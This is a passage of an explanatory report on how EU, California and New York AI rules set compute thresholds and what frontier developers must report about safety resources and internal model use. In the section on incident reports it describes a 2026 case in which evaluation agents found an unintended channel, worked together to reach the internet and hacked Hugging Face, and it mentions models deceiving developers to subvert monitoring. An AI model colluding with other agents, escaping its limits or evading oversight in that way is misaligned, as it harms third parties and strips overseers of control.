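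Other cases are harder. Developers may use one dataset for several models, and the guidelines don't explain whether to divide the compute used to generate it among those models or count it in full for each. A company that buys data from a supplier may not know which model generated the data. If a company trains on its own chatbot's past answers, a literal reading of the guidelines could count some of the compute it used to serve customers.

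Erben and colleagues have some sympathy for leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Their own test would exclude it when developers can easily reuse the data for other models, just as nobody counts the effort that went into human writing. But they acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation, so the Commission would have had trouble dropping it from the guidelines without contradicting the recital.

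### When the Commission has to be told

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then. Otherwise, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as it develops the model, including after release.

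Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the draft did not cover notification in detail. It adds that the final text contains no significant explanation of what providers must do while a model is still in development, although the AI Office had promised to clarify this.

The notification must state the amount of compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The sample developer would report 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP before training, based on its 90-day plan. Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

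Recital 112 justifies early notification on the grounds that training requires "upfront allocation of compute resources." Here "allocation" means reserving enough chips for one model. The provider doesn't have to report how it uses its other chips.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The provider must prove this, and promising to reduce the risks is not enough. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the provider.

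### The one-third rule for modified models

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually does not become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's indicative test, it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This test does not apply to the original developer, because everything that developer does to the model after the start of pre-training belongs to the same model and counts toward the same total.

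For the sample developer's model, a third of the total is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Very few companies could afford a modification that large, and the Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the test. A company whose modification did meet it would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

If the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. This is a fortieth of the limit for a company that knows the sample developer's figure. Since the Act doesn't entitle downstream companies to that figure, a company planning a large modification has good reason to ask for it in its contract.

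### Can anyone check the figure?

The documentation form already allows rough checks of the training total against chip-days, model size and energy. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between the hardware-based and architecture-based figures as evidence of non-compliance. Smaller gaps are hard to interpret because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The provider supplies every input, so direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

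Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence. They already collect data on their customers' workloads for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues explain that this data could show how much compute a developer has rented and roughly how much of it went to large training runs. A regulator that used this data to verify one model's total would also learn something about how the developer divides its compute.

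The practical obstacles are considerable. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help or have to enforce its law abroad. The evidence is also less independent when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or the same, as with Google. The study discusses finding undeclared training runs by identifying cloud companies' largest customers, mapping big computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. It also proposes investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. These are the views of outside experts, not the Commission's position.

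### The threshold in 2026

Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold through a delegated act. Both the industry submission and Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues argued that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. If the threshold were raised to 10^26, the presumption would no longer apply to GPT-4o, by Epoch AI's estimate of its compute, but the sample developer's model would still be well above the threshold.

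The Commission does not appear to have made this change. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, lists no new compute threshold among the Digital Omnibus amendments and still gives 10^23 FLOP as the test for general-purpose models. Its 2026 date for the guidelines looks like a mistake rather than a sign of a revised version, since the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them to July 18, 2025 and lists no later edition.

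## What does the EU Code of Practice ask about safety resources and AI used in research?

The EU's training compute total leaves out most research and purely diagnostic safety testing. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice addresses both more directly. It requires signatories to give appropriate resources to the people who manage risk, and to describe how they use AI models to build other models. None of these clauses requires a figure for compute or AI labor.

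### Who has signed

The chapter is a voluntary way to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. As with the Transparency Chapter, a provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The clauses below therefore bind only signatories.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign, and Meta was still not on the list a year later. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on it either.

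Many of the 21 are small companies that probably have no model the chapter covers. The independent experts who wrote the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models, according to their statement in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the chapter's vice-chairs.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice in managing risk. That may well be true of the chapter as a whole, but its demands on resources are much looser:

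| Clause | What it requires | Who sees the result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 8.2 | A practice: management oversees appropriate resources for those responsible for systemic risk | Nobody automatically | Any minimum, and any comparison with capabilities work |
| Appendix 3.4 | A practice: adequate compute and staff for evaluation teams | AI Office, through the description below | Safety work other than evaluation |
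| Measure 7.3, on evaluators | A description of their access and resources | AI Office | Units, and the company's total compute |
| Measure 7.1 | A description of how the model has been and will be used, including on other models | AI Office | The amount of use |
| Measure 7.3, on the next six months | A high-level description of development plans, including the use of other AI models | AI Office | The amount of AI labor, and whether the plan came true |
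| Measure 10.1 | Records that show adherence | AI Office, on request | A standard set of resource figures |

### How much is "appropriate"?

Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management bodies, such as its board and top executives, to oversee the resources given to people with responsibility for systemic risk. The resources must include staff, money, information and compute, in amounts appropriate to the risks.

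The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It also makes lists like this one a minimum, so a company that gave these people no compute would break its commitment. The company has to judge for itself how much to give them, because the clause sets no minimum amount above zero and makes no comparison with spending on capabilities.

The sample developer spends 105 million chip-hours a year on safety, or 3% of its compute. If it doubled the rest of its compute and left safety unchanged, the share would fall to about 1.5%, and the developer could still argue that it was complying with the Code.

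There is a reasonable case for tying safety resources to risk rather than to a fixed share of compute. A company that doubles its compute to serve more customers hasn't necessarily made its models twice as dangerous, so a fixed share could require it to add safety resources for little purpose. If the extra compute went into research that produced a more dangerous model, Measure 8.2 would require more safety resources. But the AI Office would have to understand the company's risks in detail before it could say that 105 million chip-hours was too few, and the clause doesn't require the company to report even that number.

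The resources that Measure 8.2 covers would not add up to a safety budget. Under Measure 8.1, the people responsible for systemic risk include executives who run the business activities that create it, such as the head of research. Most of a head of research's compute goes to capabilities. A team studying how to align future models, however, might have no assigned responsibility for systemic risk, in which case Measure 8.2 would not clearly cover its compute. A company that wanted to report a figure under Measure 8.2 would first have to decide which of the head of research's chips to count.

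### How companies fill in the clause

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how it manages systemic risk, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe how the signatory allocates responsibility for systemic risk, but that item doesn't mention resources.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template that companies can adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template has a separate heading for resource allocation, and its summary mentions commitments on the subject without stating an amount. METR labels the material on Measures 7 to 10 as additional in the template's key because it interprets the required description of risk management as covering only Commitments 2 to 6.

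That interpretation looks too narrow. The Code's glossary includes governance measures under Commitments 7 to 10 among systemic risk mitigations, and Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description of the processes for mitigation. On this reading, a Framework should explain how the company decides on safety resources, though it might be enough to state in one sentence that the board reviews them every year.

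The frameworks that companies had published by autumn 2025 concentrated on who makes decisions. Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, set the documents of five US developers beside the Code's governance measures:

- At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed, and their decisions then go to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
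- At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leadership can reject, and a board committee provides oversight.
- Google DeepMind names several internal councils that may review its response plans.
- Meta refers to a leadership team without making clear who is on it.
- xAI does not explicitly define how it reaches decisions on deployment.

None of the entries includes a budget, a compute figure or a share of staff. The only staffing number in the comparison is for Z.ai, which had 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on its safety teams. Z.ai has not signed the Code and had no public safety framework. The comparison table may omit details, and some of these documents have since changed. For example, Anthropic moved to version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026.

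Signatories could agree on a more precise meaning of "appropriate" through the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that works on applying the Code consistently. Its third meeting dealt with forecasting risks and identifying harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. CADE also reported that members discussed model safety, risk management and copyright at the fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026.

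### Compute for evaluators

Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give adequate resources to the teams that test a model for dangerous capabilities and other sources of systemic risk. These resources include time, staff, engineering support and a compute budget large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators. The appendix gives an amount only for time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

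"Adequate" is easier to test here than "appropriate" in Measure 8.2. An AI agent that fails a hacking task in ten attempts might succeed in a thousand, so a small compute budget can make a model look safer than it is. If a model's scores were still rising when the compute ran out, the AI Office would have some evidence that the budget was too small, without needing to know what the company spent on capabilities.

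Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe in its Model Report the access and other resources it gave to internal and external evaluators. The Model Report is the safety and security report that signatories send to the AI Office for each model. External evaluators can also send their part directly to the AI Office.

This is the closest the chapter comes to asking developers to report safety compute. Suppose the sample developer's internal evaluators used 5 million chip-hours to test its main model. The company could describe their compute by reporting that number, or by writing that the team had priority access to a cluster and never ran short. The Code says that the level of detail should be proportionate to the risks, so the AI Office could argue for getting the number when a model is especially dangerous.

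Even with the number, the AI Office would see only 5 million chip-hours, about 5% of the developer's safety compute and 0.14% of its total compute. It would not see the other 100 million chip-hours of safety work, including alignment research, or the 1,367 million for capabilities experiments and research agents.

Companies must send the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must justify the decision to proceed and explain any material changes in the risk landscape. It doesn't have to cover evaluators' resources or the model's use in research, so the AI Office may receive those descriptions after the public has started using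 the model.

The public may never see what signatories report, because Measure 10.2 requires them to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Companies can also remove sensitive commercial information. The summaries must describe the risk assessment results and mitigations at a high level, but they don't have to mention compute.

### AI models that help build other models

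Under Measure 7.1, companies are to describe the model's past and expected uses, including any role in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. In the glossary, "use" includes use by the company itself. Measure 7.1 is the only clause in the chapter that directly requests information about a model's past use inside the company.

Under the clause, developers don't have to report how much work the model did. Suppose research agents' share of the sample developer's 1,367 million chip-hours for experiments and agents rose in a year from 10% (137 million) to 30% (410 million). In both years, the developer could accurately say that the model writes research code and runs experiments under human supervision. The clause also mentions overseeing and evaluating models alongside developing them, so a developer can list safety and capabilities uses together without saying which is larger.

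Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that Measure 7.1 doesn't specify what companies should disclose about internal use. Among other things, they suggest that companies report what share of their internal inference runs on models deployed for sensitive work such as AI research. Companies would measure this in FLOP, chip-hours or tokens and average it over the month before publication.

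The proposed ratio would help outsiders judge how capable a company's internal systems are, but it would be a poor measure of the amount of AI labor. If internal inference grew tenfold and the mix of models stayed the same, the ratio would not change. It also wouldn't separate safety research from capabilities research, because Charnock and colleagues count both as sensitive work.

They acknowledge that detailed figures could reveal a company's research strategy. Publishing figures that show a large shift toward internal use could also push competitors to automate their own research faster. They suggest publishing normalized or high-level summaries and giving the more sensitive figures to regulators in confidence. The second concern applies less to the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office under a duty of confidentiality.

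Measure 7.3 also requires the company to give a high-level description of the "techniques and assets" it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including other AI models and systems. The company must also explain how future versions and more advanced models may differ in their capabilities and tendencies. "Assets" could reasonably include chips, but the clause doesn't mention compute. The Code also says that information about future plans may change, so a company that planned to use a few agents and ended up using thousands would not necessarily have broken its commitment.

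Signatories generally have to update the Model Report for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, so the AI Office can compare the last plan with the new account of what happened. This may show that a company has started using AI for a new kind of research task, but probably not how much labor that involves.

### Models that stay inside the company

Under the Code, a company's first Model Report on a model is not due until it places the model on the market, so it can use the model internally before reporting on it. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The Model Report must explain how the company has already used the model, so earlier internal work should eventually appear there.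 If the company never places the model on the market, the report may never become due.

Whether the AI Act covers purely internal models is disputed. Delaney and colleagues describe the EU rules as less clear-cut than those in California and New York, but say the Code arguably covers internal use. They cite the definition of "use" and the Code's requirements to consider a model's ability to automate AI research and to guard against sabotage by models inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says signatories must test internal models for the ability to automate AI research if the Act covers those models.

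The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the independent experts wrote, was clearer about internal use than the final Code. It would have required signatories to assess risks before deploying a model "internally or externally" and to document the evidence in a Model Report. The final Code still requires risk assessment throughout development and allows a company to use a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it ties the full assessment and the report to the market release, with later updates.

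The AI Office may still learn something about an unreleased model from the report on a released one, because of the questions about future models and about AI used in development. That information would be high-level and could be up to six months old.

### Records on request

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their processes, measures and key decisions on systemic risk to show the AI Office that they are following the chapter. Since the glossary treats the resource commitment as a form of mitigation, the records should include important decisions about safety resources. For example, if a board refused a safety team's request for more chips, the signatory would probably have to record that decision.

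Companies don't have to keep this information in one place and can compile it when the AI Office asks. The measure also doesn't require them to log chip-hours by purpose. A company that never calculated its safety share would have no record of that figure, although the minutes of a budget meeting might include part of the information. How much more the AI Office could ask for depends on its powers under the Act.

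### The percentages that disappeared

The second draft contained numbers. It listed "potential" key performance indicators, or KPIs, several of which compared safety work with other research:

| Indicator in the second draft | Target |
|---|---|
| Staff hours on exploratory safety research, as a share of all research hours | 10% for larger companies |
| Engineering hours on elicitation for the highest risk tiers, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% |
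| The same comparison for lower risk tiers | 33% |

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capabilities, for example through fine-tuning, better prompts or extra tools. The main text of the draft committed companies testing for the most severe risks to "roughly matching" the elicitation effort in their leading non-safety projects. A further indicator was that a company had concluded, in its own assessment, that it had allocated appropriate resources across the organization.

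The 10% target was a real safety share, with both a numerator and a denominator. For a company with 1,000 researchers working equal hours, it would have meant the equivalent of 100 people on exploratory safety research. (The target for small companies and those that release only open-source models was zero.)

The indicator would have been a poor measure of AI labor, however, because it counted only staff hours. If the company gave thousands of research agents to its capabilities teams and none to the 100 safety researchers, the indicator would have stayed at 10%. It also covered only exploratory work, which is a narrow part of safety. Companies could have raised their score by relabeling projects.

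It was unclear whether the elicitation targets compared elicitation hours with all the engineering hours on the largest project or only with its elicitation hours. If the largest project was a flagship model that took 400,000 engineering hours, the first reading would have required 300,000 hours of elicitation for the highest risk tiers, which seems far more than the draft's main text was meant to require.

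In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the key performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. It said the drafters had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and one of its drafting principles was to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics that companies could get around. That risk is a fair objection to the 10% target, but reporting the share without a target would have avoided some of the pressure to relabel work and still given the AI Office a number to question.

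The final Code still sets a standard for elicitation, but companies must now at least match both what relevant malicious users could get out of the model and how the company expects people to use it. This is probably a better test of whether an evaluation is good enough, because the danger depends on what those malicious users can do. Companies also no longer have to compare the effort they put into finding dangerous capabilities with the effort they put into building useful ones.

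## How do California and New York use compute to decide who is covered?

California and New York cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Neither statute requires a developer to report how many operations it used, publicly or to the state.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets up two tiers. The first tier, "frontier developer", covers any company that has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a specialized model for predicting protein structures wouldn't count at any size. The threshold includes integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, so that a developer can't avoid it by switching number formats.

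The second tier also depends on revenue. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a frontier developer with no revenue of its own still qualifies if its parent company has enough. Large frontier developers have to publish and report considerably more about catastrophic risk.

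New York's amended RAISE Act will use nearly identical definitions from January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute.

### What goes into the 10^26

Both states count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

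The EU's cumulative total also includes private synthetic data, which neither state's definition mentions. The sample developer would therefore count 3.0 × 10^26 for California and New York and 4.0 × 10^26 for the EU. It is over the threshold either way, but a smaller developer might not be. With a main run of 8 × 10^25 and another 4 × 10^25 spent generating private training data, it would reach 1.2 × 10^26 by the EU's method and stay at 8 × 10^25 on a plain reading of the state laws. (A state could argue that generating the data was part of training, since the definitions list what the count "shall include" and don't claim to be complete.)

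The statutes give no formula for estimating compute and no margin of error. A developer whose hardware-based and architecture-based estimates fall on opposite sides of 10^26 operations would have to decide for itself which one to use.

Coverage is less obvious when a company fine-tunes someone else's model. Suppose a startup uses 10^23 operations to adapt an open model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The adapted model is over the threshold because the count includes the original training run. But the startup appears not to be covered, because a frontier developer must itself have used that much compute or intend to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for New York in the easier case of companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

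### How the money test changed

The compute threshold barely moved in three years of drafting, while the money test changed several times:

| Version | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations | Training compute worth over $100 million |
| SB 53, March 2025 | None | Training compute costing at least $100 million |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | Over 10^26 | None |
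| SB 53, with the committee amendments of July 2025 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $100 million |
| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the upper tier only |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Over 10^26, except for distilled models | Final training run worth over $100 million, or over $5 million for a distilled model |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the upper tier only |

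SB 1047 was California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, its cost test used average cloud prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The legal blog Inside Global Tech explained that the dollar threshold was meant to exclude models from small companies. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen with inflation.

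SB 1047 would also have covered fine-tuning by other companies. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model. SB 53 has no such rule, so a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model using 5 × 10^25 operations seems to have no duties under that law.

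Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This objection applies equally to thresholds based on computing operations and those based on dollars, but a year later he signed a bill that uses an operations threshold.

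SB 53 started with its own cost test, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By early July the bill had switched to 10^26 operations alone. The revenue test was added later that month, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains why. A working group of experts that Newsom had convened after the veto considered compute an imperfect measure, best used as an easy-to-apply first filter to find developers that may need closer scrutiny. To spare smaller startups, the bill's author agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently mentioned in its own transparency proposal.

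(The same analysis describes the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A developer would need about 100 billion H100s to reach that speed.)

The revenue threshold rose to $500 million by early September. A later edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated September 11, lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue moved from the full duties to the lighter ones. But one with $50 million gained some duties, because the July amendments would have exempted it entirely and the final bill applies its lower tier to every frontier developer.

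### Working out a compute cost

New York kept the cost test for longer. The text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defines "compute cost" in enough detail to calculate one:

compute cost = chip-hours in the final training run × average published US cloud price when training starts

At 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, a model that barely exceeded the compute threshold would have cost about $140 million, which is also above the $100 million threshold.

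The price is a market average, so it doesn't matter what the developer paid. This makes sense for a company like Google, which designs its own chips and has no rental bill for them. It also prevents a developer from falling below the threshold because of a large discount. But a published average is hard to find. Cloud companies offer several prices for the same chip, depending on how long the customer commits for, and some chips may not be available to rent at all. The developer had to make a reasonable assessment, but the text did not require it to show how it did so.

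The definition covered only the final training run and excluded experiments, failed runs and synthetic data, so even a developer that published its compute cost would have revealed only a small part of its spending. The phrase "final training run" is also unclear for a model trained in stages, where reinforcement learning may come months after pre-training.

The working group had a more general objection, quoted in the Assembly committee's July analysis, that monetary cost is difficult to calibrate across developers. For example, at $1.50 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs $105 million at 40% utilization and $94 million at 45%, so a developer with slightly better engineers could have trained the same model and fallen below the law's $100 million threshold. Falling prices would have had the same effect for all developers. Once an H100-hour cost less than about $1.42, a model could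 pass 10^26 operations at 40% utilization and still cost less than $100 million.

### What happened to distilled models

Under the December text, a model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million, regardless of how many operations it took. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill had no minimum cost for distilled models. The EU's training total largely leaves out distillation.

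The clause had a narrow reach because all the safety duties fell on "large developers". A large developer was a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. Training one ordinary frontier model was enough to pass that figure. A company that only distilled other developers' models, at just over $5 million each, would have needed almost 20 of them to pass it. In practice the clause would mainly have affected large developers that distilled their own models, since each small version costing more than $5 million would have needed its own safety precautions before release.

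Hochul had signed the bill on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, dates the amendment's final passage to March 11, 2026 and her signature to March 27. The December text was due to take effect on its ninetieth day, March 19, so the cost test may formally have been law for about a week before the amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

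The amendment repealed the December text and replaced it with the California definitions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The new text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), doesn't mention distillation. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. The larger model's compute probably doesn't count toward that total. But if the developer built the smaller model from the larger one's weights, a regulator could call it a modification of "a preceding foundation model" and count the larger model's compute too.

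### Three invented developers

The following companies show what New York gained and lost in the change. The costs are for H100s at 40% utilization and $2 an hour, and each company has trained only the model listed.

| Developer | Training compute | Compute cost | Annual revenue | December 2025 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded startup | 2 × 10^26 | $281 million | $40 million | Large developer, with all the duties | Frontier developer, with the lighter duties |
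| Established software company | 6 × 10^25 | $84 million | $20 billion | Not covered | Not covered |
| Company that distils another developer's frontier model | 8 × 10^24 | $11 million | $300 million | The model is a frontier model, but the company has no duties | Not covered |

The startup is the only one whose own duties change. The amendment moves it to the lighter tier because it has few customers, even though it has the most capable model of the three, on the usual assumption that more compute means more capability. If its revenue passed $500 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in 2028 without changing its model.

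Revenue is easier to measure than compute cost because companies already calculate it for their accounts, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of the average chip price. It also shows which companies can afford compliance staff. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, particularly when a lab uses its best models internally and sells little.

Neither version covers the software company, although it earns 500 times as much as the startup. It could train ten models of this size in a year, using a total of 6 × 10^26 operations, and still not be covered, because neither version adds together the operations of separate models. In the EU, each of those models would be at six times the threshold for systemic risk, and the company would have to notify the Commission about every one.

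If the company that distils had also trained the larger model, both models would have been frontier models under the December text. Under the amended text, the company would still be a frontier developer because of the larger model, but the smaller one would not be a frontier model. California has the same gap because it defines a frontier model the same way.

### Who checks the count?

In California, a developer that estimates it trained its largest model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the law's threshold, doesn't have to report that estimate to anyone. A developer whose estimate is above the threshold doesn't have to register either. Outsiders may infer that a company considers itself covered when it publishes the documents the law requires, but those documents don't have to include its estimate.

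New York goes slightly further by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state opened registration in November 2026, ahead of a January 1 deadline. The statute lists names, addresses, owners and contacts as items for the statement. The state will publish a list of the companies that file, so the public will know that each is above both thresholds, but not whether a developer is at 1.1 × 10^26 operations or 10^27.

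By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify who is covered. The department can only advise. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November, but changing the 10^26 or $500 million threshold would take a new act of the Legislature.

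The working group had also advised policymakers to monitor how developers divide compute between building and deploying models, because that was changing quickly. Neither state's law mentions this division.

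## What must covered developers tell California and New York?

Developers above the states' thresholds must describe their models, explain how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. Neither state requires these documents to include figures for compute, energy, staff or safety spending. The closest requirement in either law to reporting on AI labor is a confidential summary of the risks from a company's internal use of its own models.

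### The transparency report

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include seven items, most of which would appear on an ordinary product page: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

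Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps taken under their safety framework. A company could describe the evaluators' involvement in hours or chip-hours, or it could simply write that an outside firm tested the model for two weeks.

Anyone can read the California report, but it doesn't have to include the compute and energy figures that the EU's Model Documentation Form contains, which the public has no right to see. California's law encourages developers to publish more than the minimum, and they can put the required items in a system card, the longer document that many companies release with a model.

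Developers don't need a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company, because the requirement applies only to models they deploy. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

### The published framework

Large frontier developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" and review it at least once a year. It has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

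- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
- applying mitigations
- reviewing assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally"
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- responding to critical safety incidents
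- governing all of this inside the company
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

None of these is about compute, energy, headcount or budget. A company could use the governance topic to explain how it staffs and funds safety work, but naming the committee that approves releases would probably be enough. The frameworks published by autumn 2025 mostly just named the committee.

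The law doesn't define "extensively". A company could define it by compute, for example as more than 1% of its inference in a month, so readers would at least know how much use leads to a review. It could also choose a definition without a number.

If a company volunteered a figure in its framework, that figure would have legal force, because a large frontier developer must comply with its own framework or risk a civil penalty. Suppose the sample developer wrote that safety would always get at least 3% of its compute. If it then cut the share to 2% without first changing the framework, it would be in breach. If the change to the framework were material, it would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The risk of a penalty makes a voluntary figure more credible, but it also gives the company a good legal reason to leave the figure out.

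Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers might therefore learn that a framework contains a compute figure but not what the figure is.

### Incident reports

Frontier developers of both tiers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES covers the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

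The last item could show that something went wrong with a company's own agents, but few incidents are likely to qualify. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of a group of agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

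This may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, the incident would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count, though a test of hacking skills is arguably not such an evaluation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that late amendments had narrowed some types of incident to those that result in harm.

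Even a report on such a case wouldn't have to give the number of agents or the compute they used.

### Summaries of internal-use risk

SB 53 addresses internal use most directly in a separate reporting requirement. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing.

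The duty applies to unreleased models because the definition of a frontier model depends on training compute, not release. This is an advantage over the EU Code, which does not require the first Model Report until a model goes on the market.

The word "any" weakens the duty considerably, because a developer only has to summarize assessments it has made, and the law doesn't set how often it must make them. On a literal reading, the sample developer could assess internal use each January, send one summary and have nothing to send for the rest of the year. It couldn't avoid assessments altogether, since its framework must cover how it assesses this risk and it must follow that framework. Cal OES might argue that a quarterly schedule implies quarterly assessments, but the text doesn't clearly support that.

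The law also doesn't specify what a summary must contain. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that leads to the state's reporting portal, lists the summaries as one of two types of report and repeats the statute, but gives no instructions on length, level of detail or method. Any extra fields in the portal's form would not add to what the statute requires.

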